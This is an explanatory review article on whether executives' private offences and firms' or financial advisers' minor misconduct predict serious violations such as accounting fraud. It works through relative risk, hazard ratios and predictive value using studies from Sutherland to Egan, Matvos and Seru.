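# Whether minor misconduct by executives and companies predicts serious violations

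## The question, the rival explanations and the measures of prediction

Researchers in finance, management and criminology have studied whether minor violations by executives and companies predict serious ones. Minor violations, such as speeding, paperwork breaches and late reports, do little direct harm and draw small penalties. Serious violations, such as accounting fraud, fatal safety failures and major pollution offences, do great harm or draw severe sanctions. An auditor might learn that a client's chief executive has several traffic convictions, or a safety regulator with forty inspectors and several thousand plants might notice that one plant keeps sending its reports in late. Each must then decide whether to look harder, and how much harder.

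People who say that small violations go with large ones may mean any of three things. They may mean only that the two are correlated, so that firms with minor violations also tend to have more serious ones. They may mean that a minor violation helps an observer forecast a serious one, which requires the record to add something to what the observer already knows. For example, a large company runs more plants and files more reports than a small one, so it collects more citations and more scandals, and a regulator who already knows the company's size may learn little from its citation count. Or they may mean that the small violation causes the large one. A forecast can be useful without a causal link, as when a car insurer charges more to a driver with unpaid parking tickets without believing that tickets cause crashes. But a regulator can't prevent fraud by eliminating late reports if late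 reports don't lead to fraud.

### Why the two might go together

Researchers have offered five main explanations for why minor misconduct might predict serious violations. The character explanation is that some people are more willing than others to break rules of any kind, so an executive who speeds is also more likely to falsify accounts. The organisational explanation is that weak controls, poor training or pressure for results allow both small and large breaches, whoever is in charge. The third explanation is escalation, in which a small wrong leads to a bigger one, as when a manager who inflates one quarter's profit has to hide the gap in the next. The fourth is peer influence, in which people pick up misconduct from coworkers, or from directors who sit on the boards of two companies (a board interlock). The last is closer scrutiny, in which regulators watch known offenders more carefully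 and so catch more of their violations.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same company. *Corporate recidivism in emerging economies*, which followed 1,036 listed Chinese companies from 2001 to 2008, found evidence that conditions inside a company, imitation of other organisations and outsiders' evaluations of the company all influence repeated misconduct.

The five explanations rest on a distinction that statisticians draw between a stable difference and state dependence. Suppose that gym members who miss Monday's session are also more likely to miss Wednesday's. This could be a stable difference, meaning that a lasting trait, such as a dislike of exercise, produces both absences. It could also be state dependence, meaning that the first absence itself makes the next more likely. Missing Monday may have broken the habit for members who would otherwise have gone on Wednesday.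 Monday's attendance sheet predicts Wednesday's equally well in both cases. To tell them apart, one would need an event that kept out half the members at random on Monday, such as a burst pipe. If those members then missed Wednesday more often than the rest, that would show that missing Monday made them more likely to miss Wednesday.

The character and weak-controls explanations attribute both minor and serious violations to stable differences between people or firms. Escalation is state dependence, meaning that minor misconduct itself makes a serious violation more likely. Researchers still disagree in large part because they rarely find cases where chance, rather than character or weak controls, led to the minor misconduct.

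The kind of past violation can also help distinguish between the explanations. A record is same-domain if the past violations are of the same kind as the one being predicted, and cross-domain if they are of a different kind. Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, argue that a company that keeps breaking one type of rule may lack the expertise to comply with it, while one that breaks many different rules more probably has a cultural or structural problem. On that reasoning, a cross-domain link, such as one between safety citations and later accounting fraud, is the more interesting finding because ignorance of one regulation cannot explain it.

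Small and large violations may also differ in their causes. McKendall and Wagner (1997), in *Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality*, studied violations of federal environmental law at 80 US industrial organisations. Lower industry profitability was associated with a higher number of serious violations, both alone and in combination with factors such as the organisation's size, complexity and ethical climate. None of these factors was associated with the number of nonserious violations. With only 80 organisations, the study could easily have missed a weak association, so the result casts some doubt on the idea that minor violations predict serious ones but does not refute it.

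### What the records record

Studies of accounting fraud mostly rely on Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases (AAERs) from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices securities markets and the accounts of listed companies. The SEC publishes an AAER when it takes action over accounting or auditing, often years after the conduct. AAERs therefore cover only cases that the SEC found and thought worth bringing, and they miss fraud that nobody caught.

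A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. Restatements cover more cases than enforcement releases but are less selective, because companies restate after honest mistakes as well as after fraud. Some researchers instead look for signs of earnings management, which is the use of accounting discretion, within the rules or beyond them, to make reported profit look better. They estimate it from the accounts themselves, whether or not an authority has found anything wrong.

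A regulatory citation is an agency's written finding that a company broke a particular rule, usually after an inspection. Its official grade can mislead readers about the harm done. US workplace-safety law calls a violation serious if death or serious physical harm could probably result, so a "serious" citation may concern an unguarded machine that has hurt nobody. The penalty is no more reliable for judging how serious a violation was. *Corporate Violations*, by Clinard, Yeager and Clinard, found that about two-thirds of the serious violations in its data drew only administrative penalties, as did all of the minor ones.

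### The measures, on one invented table

Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 firms that have had no serious violations, notes which have a minor violation on record, and follows all of them for two years. The figures are invented.

| | Serious violation within two years | No serious violation | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Minor violation on record | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| No record | 10 | 790 | 800 |
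| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all firms that commit the serious violation in the period: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

Relative risk is the rate among firms with a record divided by the rate among firms without one. Among the 200 firms with a record, the rate is 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. Among the other 800, it is 10 ÷ 800, or 1.25%. The relative risk is therefore 5 ÷ 1.25, or 4.

The hazard ratio makes a similar comparison but accounts for time. A hazard is the rate at which firms that have not yet had a serious violation have their first one. If five firms in each row of the table have theirs in the first year and five in the second, the first-year hazards are 5 ÷ 200 (2.5%) and 5 ÷ 800 (0.625%), a ratio of 4. At the start of the second year, 195 and 795 firms have not had a serious violation, so the hazards are 5 ÷ 195 (2.56%) and 5 ÷ 795 (0.63%), a ratio of about 4.1. A statistical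 model would usually combine the two years into one figure slightly above 4. When serious violations are this rare, the hazard ratio and the relative risk are nearly equal. Researchers prefer the hazard ratio for long studies because it can account for firms that merge or go bankrupt during the study.

Predictive value is the probability that a firm with a record goes on to commit a serious violation, which here is 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. This is the number auditors and regulators want, and it is low even though the relative risk is four. A regulator who investigated all 200 firms with a record would find 10 future violators and 190 firms that would not commit a serious violation, and would miss the 10 future violators with clean records.

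The likelihood ratio measures how much more common a record is among serious violators than among other firms. Half of the violators have one (10 ÷ 20, or 50%), against 19.4% of the other firms (190 ÷ 980), so the ratio is about 2.6. It can be used to convert a starting probability into a revised one. Before looking at the record, the odds of a serious violation are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives 1 to 19, which is the same probability of 5%.

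The same likelihood ratio gives a much higher predictive value where serious violations are common. Fortune (1980) examined 1,043 major corporations and found that 117, or 11%, had been involved in at least one case of bribery, criminal fraud, illegal political contributions, tax evasion or criminal antitrust violation since 1970. If a record of minor misconduct had a likelihood ratio of 2.6 in that group too, its predictive value would be about 25% instead of 5%.

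Any such base rate may be unreliable. Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, point out that the US government publishes crime statistics for ordinary offences but does not try to measure corporate crime. Fortune could count only cases that had ended in a conviction, a consent decree or a similar settlement.

### From Sutherland to Baucus and Near

The study of corporate records began with the criminologist Edwin Sutherland, who coined the term "white-collar crime". In *Is "White Collar Crime" Crime?* (1945), he reviewed court and commission decisions against the 70 largest US industrial and mercantile corporations under laws on antitrust, false advertising, labour relations, and patents and copyright. He found 547 adverse decisions, an average of 7.8 per corporation, with at least one against every corporation.

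Sutherland's book *White Collar Crime* (1949) covered a wider range of laws. According to *Reimagining Sutherland 80 years after white-collar crime* (Simpson, 2019), the total had by then reached 980 decisions, an average of 14 for each corporation over a corporate life of about 45 years. Sutherland classed 97.1% of the corporations as recidivists, meaning that they had two or more adverse decisions. He thought the violations were deliberate. He also emphasized the role of businessmen's associates, among whom an executive who broke regulatory law did not usually lose standing.

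Critics objected to Sutherland's use of the word "crime". Criminal courts had made only 158 of the 980 decisions, and the legal scholar Paul Tappan argued in 1947 that only the criminal process could establish that a crime had taken place. The record is also of little use for prediction, because almost every corporation had one. The 97.1% who were recidivists in Sutherland's sense were 68 of the 70 corporations. Suppose that ten of the 70 had gone on to commit the gravest offences, and that all ten were recidivists. Then 58 of the other 60 were recidivists too, and the likelihood ratio is 1.03, which is almost worthless. An average of fourteen decisions in 45 years is also only about one every three years, for some of the largest organisations in the country. Sutherland showed that violations were widespread and persistent among giant companies, but not that minor violations predicted serious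 ones.

Such figures depend a good deal on the definition of a recidivist. Lund and Sarin count a public company as one only if federal prosecutors brought more than one case against it between 2001 and 2018. That is a far narrower test than two adverse decisions of any kind in half a century.

Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager published the next large investigation as a book in 1980. They gathered the actions that 24 federal agencies began or completed in 1975 and 1976 against 582 of the largest publicly owned US corporations, and graded the violations as serious, moderate or minor. They always graded paperwork failures as minor and antitrust violations as moderate or serious. This time the companies differed, with about 40% facing no new federal action in the two years and one facing 62. Among the 477 manufacturers, 83 had five or more violations. The car, drug and oil-refining industries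 accounted for almost half of all violations.

Forecasting requires variation of this sort, but Clinard and Yeager mostly tried to forecast violations from companies' finances and structure rather than from their earlier violations. Clinard and colleagues concluded that firms with poor or declining finances may be more likely to violate certain laws. Most of the other company and industry characteristics were weak predictors.

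In *Can Illegal Corporate Behavior Be Predicted?* (1991), Melissa Baucus and Janet Near used event history analysis, which models the time until an event occurs and produces hazard ratios. According to Kluin and colleagues, the sample was 182 companies from the Fortune 500, a ranking of the largest US firms, and the outcome was criminal cases. Large firms were more likely to act illegally than small ones. Scarce resources raised the probability of wrongdoing, but plentiful resources raised it more, which fits poorly with the idea that financial strain drives companies to break the law. The disagreement with Clinard and Yeager may come partly from the outcomes measured, since their earlier study counted every kind of enforcement action, including warning letters.

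Baucus and Near also found that companies with a history of repeated wrongdoing were more likely to offend again. This finding supports prediction but does not identify the cause, because stable differences between companies and state dependence would both produce the same pattern. It also provides little evidence on whether offences in one domain predict offences in another, and later work has been slow to address that question. Most of the 33 longitudinal studies of corporate crime that Kluin and colleagues reviewed cover only one or two types of offence.

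## Executives' private offences as a sign of character

A company's record of repeated wrongdoing can't show whether the cause is the company or the people who run it. Executives' private conduct can help to separate the two, because weak accounting controls and pressure to meet a profit forecast don't cause private offences such as speeding. So if executives who break rules in their private lives are also more likely to falsify accounts, the cause may well be something about the person.

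Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi argued in *A General Theory of Crime* (1990) that people who commit crimes tend to have low self-control, which makes them less likely to follow laws and social norms in general. On this view, low self-control makes both speeding and fraud more likely, and speeding does not itself lead to fraud. Speeding usually comes first because most adults can speed every day, while few people ever get the chance to falsify a listed company's accounts, and those who do are usually well into their careers.

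Such a theory is useful to auditors. A 2002 US auditing standard lists three conditions for fraud: an incentive, an opportunity, and an attitude that lets the person justify the fraud. Researchers had mostly studied incentives and opportunities, which they could estimate from pay contracts and board structures. An executive's record of private offences is one way to measure the attitude.

### The fraud firms and their matches

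Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' "off-the-job" behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, tested this idea on US companies that the SEC had caught falsifying their accounts. The detailed figures come from their 2012 working paper of the same title, and they reached the same conclusions in the published article.

The initial sample was 852 firms named in the SEC's enforcement releases (AAERs) for accounting frauds committed between 1980 and 2004. Most lacked the necessary data on share prices, accounts or executive pay, which left 109 firms. About 70% of these had begun their frauds between 1997 and 2001, so the sample is heavily weighted towards the dot-com boom.

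The researchers matched each fraud firm with the control firm in the same broad industry group whose estimated probability of fraud was closest to its own. They estimated this probability from each firm's size, debt, share-price performance, volatility and market valuation, and from the age of its chief executive officer (CEO). Licensed private investigators then searched federal, state and county databases for the CEOs' convictions, which included traffic violations, drunk driving, drug offences, reckless endangerment and domestic violence. A CEO counted as having a record if they had any such conviction by the year before the fraud began.

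Of the 109 CEOs at fraud firms, 22 had a record (20%), compared with 5 of the 109 at control firms (about 4.5%). Davidson and colleagues then fitted a hazard model to 1,703 firm-years, controlling for past performance and the frequency of fraud in the industry. The hazard of fraud was about 2.2 times as high at firms whose CEO had a record, and the hazard that the SEC would name the CEO as a perpetrator was about 7.5 times as high.

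These ratios describe only the matched sample. Of the 27 CEOs with records, 22 (81%) ran fraud firms, but the researchers had chosen half the firms in the sample because they had committed fraud. The probability of fraud at an ordinary listed company whose CEO has a record is far lower.

The matching was also incomplete. Fraud firms appeared in an average of 355 press articles a year, compared with 184 for the control firms, and more stock analysts followed them. This could matter if the SEC is more likely to catch fraud at prominent companies. When Davidson and colleagues added press coverage to the model, the hazard ratio for fraud fell only from 2.2 to 2.0. Models with other control variables, including the CEO's wealth and a standard score for the risk of misstated accounts, gave ratios between 2.0 and 2.6.

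They also used a sign of earnings management that does not depend on the SEC. A company that repeatedly meets analysts' profit forecasts exactly, or beats them by one cent, may be adjusting its accounts. The share of quarters with such results was about 5.6 percentage points higher at companies run by a CEO with a record. A single such result is weak evidence of manipulation, since many companies hit forecasts honestly, but the difference makes it harder to attribute the whole pattern to the SEC's choice of cases.

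### Minor offences and serious ones

A "record" in this study could be a speeding conviction or a felony drug conviction. Only the first is minor in the ordinary sense, so the headline figures do not show whether minor offences predict fraud. Readers can use the working paper's counts to separate minor offenders from serious ones, by subtracting the CEOs with serious private offences from all those with a record.

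| CEO's private record | Fraud firms | Control firms |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one serious offence | 12 | 0 |
| Minor offences only | 10 | 5 |
| No record | 87 | 104 |
| Total | 109 | 109 |

The serious offences account for most of the difference. If CEOs with such offences were equally likely to run either kind of firm, a split as uneven as 12 to 0 would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times. By the same calculation, a split at least as uneven as the 10 to 5 for minor offences would occur about 30% of the time. Minor records were twice as common at the fraud firms, and that may be a real difference, but fifteen CEOs are too few to distinguish a doubling from no effect.

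Davidson and colleagues state in a footnote that their results also hold if they count only speeding tickets or use the number of offences, but they do not give the figures. The speeding-ticket test also leaves open the main question, whether minor offences alone predict fraud, because a CEO with both a speeding ticket and a drug conviction would still count as a ticket holder. The fraud-firm CEOs had 22 traffic offences in total and the control CEOs had 9, but some of the 22 may belong to CEOs with serious records. A better test would exclude everyone with a serious offence and compare the rest.

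The low rate among the control CEOs also needs an explanation. Dey (2022), in *When Hiring CEOs, Focus on Character*, writes that a records search on more than 1,000 US executives found infractions for 18% of the CEOs. If 18% were the normal rate on the same measure, the 20% at fraud firms would be unremarkable. The two figures may not be comparable, since Dey's covers citations for infractions, while the working paper's covers convictions from before the fraud. Still, only five control CEOs had records, and a few more would have considerably weakened the contrast with fraud firms.

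Dey reports that even minor infractions were significantly more common among CEOs of fraud firms. She advises boards to treat a speeding ticket as a warning sign, especially if the offence is recent or repeated, but not as a reason to reject a candidate. The working paper's counts support this advice much better for domestic violence or drug convictions than for speeding tickets. According to Dey, companies sometimes run background checks on outside candidates but rarely on insiders up for promotion, so many boards do not know about even serious offences.

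### The executive or the company

Even if fraud firms have more CEOs with records, the company could still be to blame. Aggressive companies might hire bold people, who happen to drive fast, and also put their accountants under pressure to inflate profits. The CEO's convictions would then predict fraud although the CEO's character had nothing to do with it. Economists call this non-random pairing of executives and companies "sorting".

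*On the Association between Individual Audit Partners' Risk Preferences*, a study of Swedish auditors, found that clients of audit partners with criminal convictions paid larger audit fees on average. Auditors usually charge more for riskier work, so one explanation is that partners with convictions take on riskier clients. This gives some reason to worry that executives with convictions may likewise end up at riskier companies.

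Davidson and colleagues found no sign in their matched sample that CEOs with records had gone to firms with weaker controls. However, they could not test for such sorting in the usual way because they could not find an instrument, which is something that affects whether a company hires a CEO with a record but has no other effect on fraud.

Instead they compared two executives at the same company. They randomly chose 75 of the 109 fraud firms and obtained the records of each firm's CEO and chief financial officer (CFO). The two executives worked under the same board and controls, and the SEC had investigated both in the same case. If weak controls or outside pressure were the whole explanation, private records should not help predict which of the two the SEC named as a perpetrator.

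Executives with records were more likely to be named by the SEC. In this subsample, 24% of all CEOs and 17% of all CFOs had a record, compared with 31% and 22% of those the SEC named. By rough count, the SEC named 23 of the 31 executives with records (74%) and 62 of the 119 without (52%). Davidson and colleagues estimated that a record raised the likelihood of being named by 42%, or by 25% when they excluded firms where the SEC had named neither executive.

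They regard this as their most convincing evidence that the link is due to the individual, and it is better evidence than the comparison between firms. But the model pooled all 150 executives without a separate term for each company, so it partly compares executives at different fraud firms. A strict comparison would use only the firms where the SEC named one executive and not the other. By the working paper's counts there were 25 such firms, and some would drop out because both executives had a record or neither did. (The counts do not quite add up, since they imply 20 firms with neither executive named and the text gives 14.) The analysis also treats all records alike, so the serious offences may again account for much of the result. The SEC may also be more willing to name an executive who already has convictions, which would reflect closer scrutiny rather than character.

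Davidson and colleagues found no clear increase in other people's misconduct or in honest mistakes under CEOs with records. Both should increase if those CEOs ran their companies carelessly. The SEC was no more likely to name other insiders in fraud at companies whose CEO had a record. To study honest mistakes, the researchers used a second sample, comparing 94 firms that had restated their accounts because of errors with 179 control firms. About 8% of the CEOs at the error firms had a record, against 7% at the control firms.

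The result for errors is weaker evidence than it may appear. The estimated hazard ratio in the main model was 1.8, which was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with ratios from about 0.9 to 3.7, a range that includes the 2.2 found for fraud. With other controls, the estimate fell to about 1.2, closer to no effect. The study therefore somewhat supports the view that these CEOs commit fraud themselves without running a generally careless company, but it can't rule out that they do both.

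A CEO's ownership of luxury goods predicted fraud by other insiders and reporting errors, but not whether the SEC would name the CEO in fraud. The researchers classed a CEO as "unfrugal" if he or she owned a car worth more than $75,000, a boat longer than 25 feet, or a home worth more than twice the typical price nearby. Under frugal CEOs, the hazard that the SEC would name another insider was 94% lower than under unfrugal ones, and the hazard of a reporting error was 41% lower. The hazard of fraud fell by about 6% with each year of a frugal CEO's tenure and rose by about 6% with each year of an unfrugal CEO's.

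Davidson and colleagues suggest that frugal CEOs insist on stricter controls, while CEOs with records are more willing to commit fraud themselves. This contrast makes the character explanation more credible, because a general difference between fraud firms and other firms would be unlikely to produce two such different patterns. It also suggests that "bad character" is too broad a term. A CEO who owns an expensive boat has broken no rule by doing so, and may run a lax company without being more likely to falsify its accounts.

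### Insider trading and trading blackouts

Accounting fraud is rare, which is one reason the first study was so small. Executives trade their own companies' shares far more often, and most of these trades are legal. The three researchers therefore turned to insider trading, where they could compare executives at the same company without waiting for the SEC to bring a case. In an early version of the resulting paper, *Executives' Legal Records and Insider Trading Activities* (2016), executives with legal records made larger profits on both purchases and sales than colleagues without records.

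High profits do not prove that an executive used confidential information, because they could also come from superior skill at valuing shares. But that skill would not obviously depend on how closely a board watches its executives, and the profit advantage was smaller at companies with strong governance and good public information, where insiders have less opportunity to exploit what they know.

Unlike the fraud study, a later version, *Executives' Legal Records and the Deterrent Effect of Corporate Governance* (2019), separates minor records from serious ones. Executives' trading profits rose with the severity of their past offences. Trading blackouts are periods when a company forbids its insiders to trade, often before it announces its results. Blackout policies reduced the profits of executives who had only traffic offences, but made no apparent difference to the profits of those with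 serious offences. Executives with serious offences were also more likely to trade during blackouts, to trade just before major news, and to report their trades to the SEC late.

This is better evidence on minor offences than the fraud study provides. Even executives with nothing worse than traffic offences seem to have taken advantage of inside information where the rules were loose, which fits the idea that private offences reveal something about a person. But these executives responded to an ordinary company rule, while those with serious records did not. A speeding ticket may therefore suggest that someone takes opportunities when they arise, while a conviction for a serious offence may suggest that rules do not restrain them. If so, minor and serious offences warn of different things, and a company with good controls has less reason to worry about the minor ones.

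### Infidelity and Nordic court records

Convictions are an imperfect measure of private conduct because they depend on the police. *Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) avoided this problem by using customer data that hackers released from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. Companies whose CEO or CFO had used the site were more than twice as likely to engage in corporate misconduct. Police officers and financial advisers who had used it were also more likely to commit misconduct at work.

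These people's private conduct entered the data without any authority having to catch them. The study therefore usefully supports the general claim that private and professional behaviour go together. It gives less support to the narrower claim about minor violations, because an affair usually involves deceiving someone close, often over a long period, and so is more like fraud than speeding is.

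Researchers in the Nordic countries have studied the criminal records of business leaders across whole stock markets. The University of Oulu's *One in five executives of Finnish publicly traded companies* describes a 2023 study of 2,201 CEOs and board members who served between 2000 and 2019. About 20% had a conviction, most often for a traffic offence such as drunk driving or endangering traffic safety. The average age at conviction was about 39, so youthful recklessness does not explain the typical case.

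Davidson and colleagues classed drunk driving as a serious offence, so many of these traffic offences were not minor. The 20% figure does show that a court record is common among executives, and most executives who have one presumably never commit accounting fraud. The Finnish researchers also found that executives with convictions worked longer at listed companies than those without. They counted convictions up to the end of each person's career, and a longer career leaves more time to be convicted, so this finding doesn't show that convictions help a career.

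In a Swedish study, *Criminal convictions and risk taking* (2014), Amir, Kallunki and Nilsson found that listed firms with more directors and CEOs who had been convicted or suspected of crimes had more volatile earnings and were slower to recognise bad news in their accounts. These firms also wrote off more goodwill, the premium paid for an acquisition above the value of its identifiable assets, because more of their acquisitions had failed. According to the University of Oulu, other studies, many of them Swedish, have linked CEOs' convictions to aggressive corporate and personal tax planning.

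In *Implications of Past Unethical Risk Behaviour of Board Members*, Hassel, Kallunki and Nilsson (2012) combined leaders' convictions, suspected crimes, unpaid debts and past bankruptcies into one measure. They expected firms whose leaders scored badly to have worse environmental performance. The business school TIAS announced the result under the title *Past unethical risk behavior of firm leaders predicts low environmental performance* (2012). The measure can't isolate minor offences, and a past bankruptcy may reflect bad luck more than bad conduct.

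The Swedish studies extend the American work but do not replicate it, because none of their outcomes is accounting fraud. Amir and colleagues argue that leaders with criminal records are more prone to take risks, which suggests a different interpretation. Someone with a taste for risk could drive too fast and overpay for companies without being dishonest.

Davidson and colleagues tested whether appetite for risk could explain the link between CEOs' legal records and fraud in their sample. They measured it by whether a CEO owned a motorcycle and by how much the company spent on research, investment and acquisitions. These measures did not correlate significantly with legal records, and records still predicted fraud after the researchers controlled for them. This weakens the risk-taking explanation but doesn't rule it out, because motorcycle ownership is a crude measure of how someone runs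 a company.

The largest of the register studies, published in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, concerns where the trait might come from. It covered nearly 76,000 CEOs and board members of Finnish limited companies between 1995 and 2019, according to the University of Oulu's *Family background strongly linked to financial misconduct by corporate executives*. Executives whose parents had convictions for financial crimes were more likely to have such convictions themselves, particularly if the parents had gone to prison. So were executives who had grown up in areas with more financial crime than average.

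In this study, executives with convictions for financial crimes were also more likely to have a spouse who had committed them, and the likelihood of such crimes rose with the length of the relationship. The researchers do not claim to have shown causation, and couples who stay together may have been more alike from the start. If spouses do influence each other, an executive's character is not fixed, because their attitude to rules can change in adulthood. A conviction from twenty years ago may then be a poor guide to the person a board is considering now. The study links financial crime only to a spouse's financial crime, so it does not test whether a traffic offence predicts anything.

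## Repeat misconduct among financial advisers

Davidson and colleagues' fraud study had only 27 chief executives with records, whereas studies of US financial advisers cover more than a million people. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US securities industry's self-regulator, overseen by the SEC, requires every broker to disclose customer complaints, regulatory actions, criminal charges, bankruptcies and dismissals after allegations. It publishes most of this on its BrokerCheck website, along with each broker's past employers. Researchers can therefore follow both offenders and non-offenders from job to job across almost the whole profession, instead of starting with known frauds and looking for comparable cases.

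Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, collected these records for about 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. They use "financial adviser" for all brokers, including the many who are also registered to give investment advice. FINRA sorts disclosures into 23 categories, and the researchers counted six of them as misconduct:

- customer complaints that ended in a settlement
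- customer complaints that ended in an award or judgment for the customer
- final actions by regulators
- final civil court actions
- criminal cases that had reached an outcome
- departures from a job after allegations of wrongdoing

They left out pending and rejected complaints and personal bankruptcies.

Most of these offences are not minor. The median payment to a customer was $40,000, and the database includes a written complaint only if the customer claims more than $5,000, according to *Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021). The adviser data are therefore better evidence on whether misconduct predicts more misconduct than on whether minor offences precede serious ones.

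### How often advisers reoffend

In an average year, 0.60% of advisers received a new misconduct disclosure, and 7.28% had at least one on their record. Of the currently registered advisers with a record, 27% had two or more. Egan and colleagues calculated that if misconduct occurred at random, about 2% of offenders would have offended again while they were in the data.

That benchmark is easy to exceed, because some advisers' jobs expose them to more complaints than others. Someone who sells annuities to hundreds of retirees will attract more complaints than someone who trades bonds for a bank. A comparison with doctors is more informative. About 1% of US doctors face a malpractice case each year, which is close to the rate of misconduct among advisers. But more than half of all doctors eventually face a case, while misconduct among advisers is concentrated in about 8% of them.

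The researchers used a linear probability model to estimate how much each characteristic adds to an adviser's chance of a new disclosure in a given year. A record of misconduct added 2.40 percentage points. They added this to the base rate of 0.60% and concluded that prior offenders are five times as likely to offend as the average adviser.

The calculation is slightly off because the 2.40 points are the gap between advisers with a record and those without, while the average includes both groups. About 7% of advisers have a record, so the figures imply a yearly risk of roughly 2.8% for prior offenders and 0.4% for everyone else, making the risk for prior offenders between six and seven times as high. Even so, about 97 in every 100 advisers with a record have no new disclosure in a given year, and advisers with clean records account for about two-thirds of new misconduct.

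The risk of another offence is highest soon after the last one. Of the advisers with a disclosure in one year, 11% had another the next year, about 4% had one in the fifth year and 1.5% had one in the ninth. Some of the early repeats may not be separate offences, since one bad product can bring complaints from several customers over two or three years. Egan and colleagues argue that this can't explain a raised risk nine years later, which is probably right, but the 11% could still include a good deal of double counting.

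The record may also simply identify advisers whose jobs attract complaints. When the researchers compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, the gap fell from 2.40 points to 1.90. That implies a rate about four times the average, although the researchers write that the fivefold difference still holds. The gap was 1.39 points when they also excluded advisers known not to deal with clients, and 1.42 in a smaller sample with controls for the money each adviser managed and the revenue they brought in. Differences in the work seem to explain part of the link, but a large part remains.

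### Severe misconduct

Egan and colleagues repeated the analysis for clearer cases of dishonesty, which they call severe misconduct. Their broader definition covers fraud, forgery, unauthorised trading, excessive trading to earn commissions, sales of unregistered securities, and misrepresenting or omitting important facts. Their narrower definition excludes misrepresentation and omission.

| Definition of misconduct | Yearly base rate | Added yearly risk with a record of the same kind |
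|---|---:|---:|
| All misconduct | 0.60% | 1.90 points |
| Severe, broader definition | 0.24% | 1.53 points |
| Severe, narrower definition | 0.13% | 1.15 points |

All three estimates compare advisers at the same firm in the same county and year. The added risk is about three times the base rate for all misconduct and almost nine times the base rate under the narrowest definition, so the finding does not depend on borderline complaints.

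However, these estimates use severe misconduct to predict severe misconduct. They do not show whether an adviser with only a lesser offence is more likely to commit fraud later. "Severe" also describes the type of allegation more than the amount of harm. The median settlement under the narrowest definition of severe misconduct was $50,000, not much above the $40,000 for misconduct in general.

### Criminal records from before the career

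Law and Mills (2019), in *Financial Gatekeepers and Investor Protection*, studied criminal records that advisers already had when they entered the profession. An employer can see such a record before the adviser meets any clients.

There were good reasons to doubt that a criminal record would predict misconduct by advisers. FINRA has let people register despite old offences that it considered "youthful indiscretions", and its examples of offences with no direct bearing on professional conduct include teenage drunk driving and drug possession. Employers and regulators had also screened the applicants, so the advisers with criminal records in the data were people whom somebody had judged safe to hire.

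Nevertheless, Law and Mills found that these advisers were over 30% more likely to draw customer complaints and engage in misconduct later. Law presented an earlier version of the study, *Do Financial Gatekeepers Under-Protect Investors?*, which found that about 2.3% of advisers had a criminal record and that they were 32% more likely to receive complaints. Their complaints were 28% more likely to end in an award or settlement, and 63% more likely to involve a settlement of over $100,000.

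The absolute effect is small. If the yearly risk for other advisers were 0.6%, a 32% increase would raise it to about 0.8%.

Law and Mills also cite criminological studies in which between 39% and 78% of white-collar offenders had earlier arrests or other criminal records. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 32% figure because they measure the share of offenders who had a record. Calculating a likelihood ratio would also require the share of comparable non-offenders who had one.

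### Same-domain and cross-domain records

Advisers with prior professional misconduct are about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser, an increase of 400%, while an old criminal record adds about 32% to the likelihood. The first increase is more than twelve times the second, but the two studies compare different groups, and several of the differences exaggerate how much more informative past professional misconduct is than a criminal record.

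The choice of reference group matters least. Comparing prior offenders with advisers who have clean records, instead of with the average adviser, raises their relative risk. Comparing them only with colleagues at the same firm and location lowers it again, to about five.

The age of the record matters more. A criminal record from before an adviser's career may be decades old, while many misconduct records are recent. By the ninth year after misconduct, an adviser's yearly risk of further misconduct was 1.5%, two and a half times the average. A nine-year-old misconduct record is still a stronger warning than an old conviction, but the gap is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

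Screening also affects both groups. About 27% of advisers leave the industry in the year after misconduct, compared with 9% of other advisers. The rest stay, partly because some firms are more willing than others to hire them. Applicants with criminal records must pass screening by employers and FINRA before they appear in the data. If that screening rejects the most dangerous applicants, the 32% understates what a criminal record would predict in an unscreened group.

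The fairest comparison is in an appendix, where Egan and colleagues entered many types of disclosure into a single model. They used the same advisers and the same outcome for every type, compared colleagues at the same firm in the same county and year, and held the other types of disclosure constant.

| Earlier record | Added yearly risk of misconduct (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Customer complaint, withdrawn | 2.40 |
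| Departure from a job after allegations | 2.12 |
| Customer complaint, settled | 2.07 |
| Customer complaint, closed without action | 1.61 |
| Final action by a regulator | 1.42 |
| Customer complaint, denied | 1.34 |
| Unpaid court judgment or lien | 1.19 |
| Criminal case that reached an outcome | 0.57 |
| Personal bankruptcy or deal with creditors | 0.23 |

A settled complaint added about three and a half times as much risk as a criminal case, so the same-domain record had a large advantage, though far less than twelve to one. The criminal category is an imperfect test of cross-domain prediction. It includes acquittals and dismissed charges, which should weaken it as a predictor, and fraud and theft committed during the adviser's career, which are hardly cross-domain and should strengthen it.

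Unpaid judgments and liens added twice as much risk as a criminal case, even though they are not professional misconduct. An adviser in debt may be under pressure to earn commissions, or some of the judgments may have come from disputes with clients.

The rows for unsuccessful complaints may be the most useful for the question of minor violations. Egan and colleagues did not count these complaints as misconduct, but an adviser whose customer had withdrawn a complaint was at least as risky as one whose firm had paid to settle. The estimate for withdrawn complaints is imprecise because very few advisers had one. But denied complaints were common, and they also predicted misconduct better than a criminal case did, so weak evidence about an adviser's work can evidently be more informative than strong evidence from elsewhere.

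An adviser's record of professional misconduct is therefore clearly better for forecasting than a criminal record from before the career began. It is worse evidence about character, because an adviser's first and second complaints may both come from the same demanding clients, risky products or badly designed commissions. None of these can explain the earlier crime. The 32% effect for such crimes is small, but it is harder to explain without supposing some lasting difference between people.

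### Erasing the record

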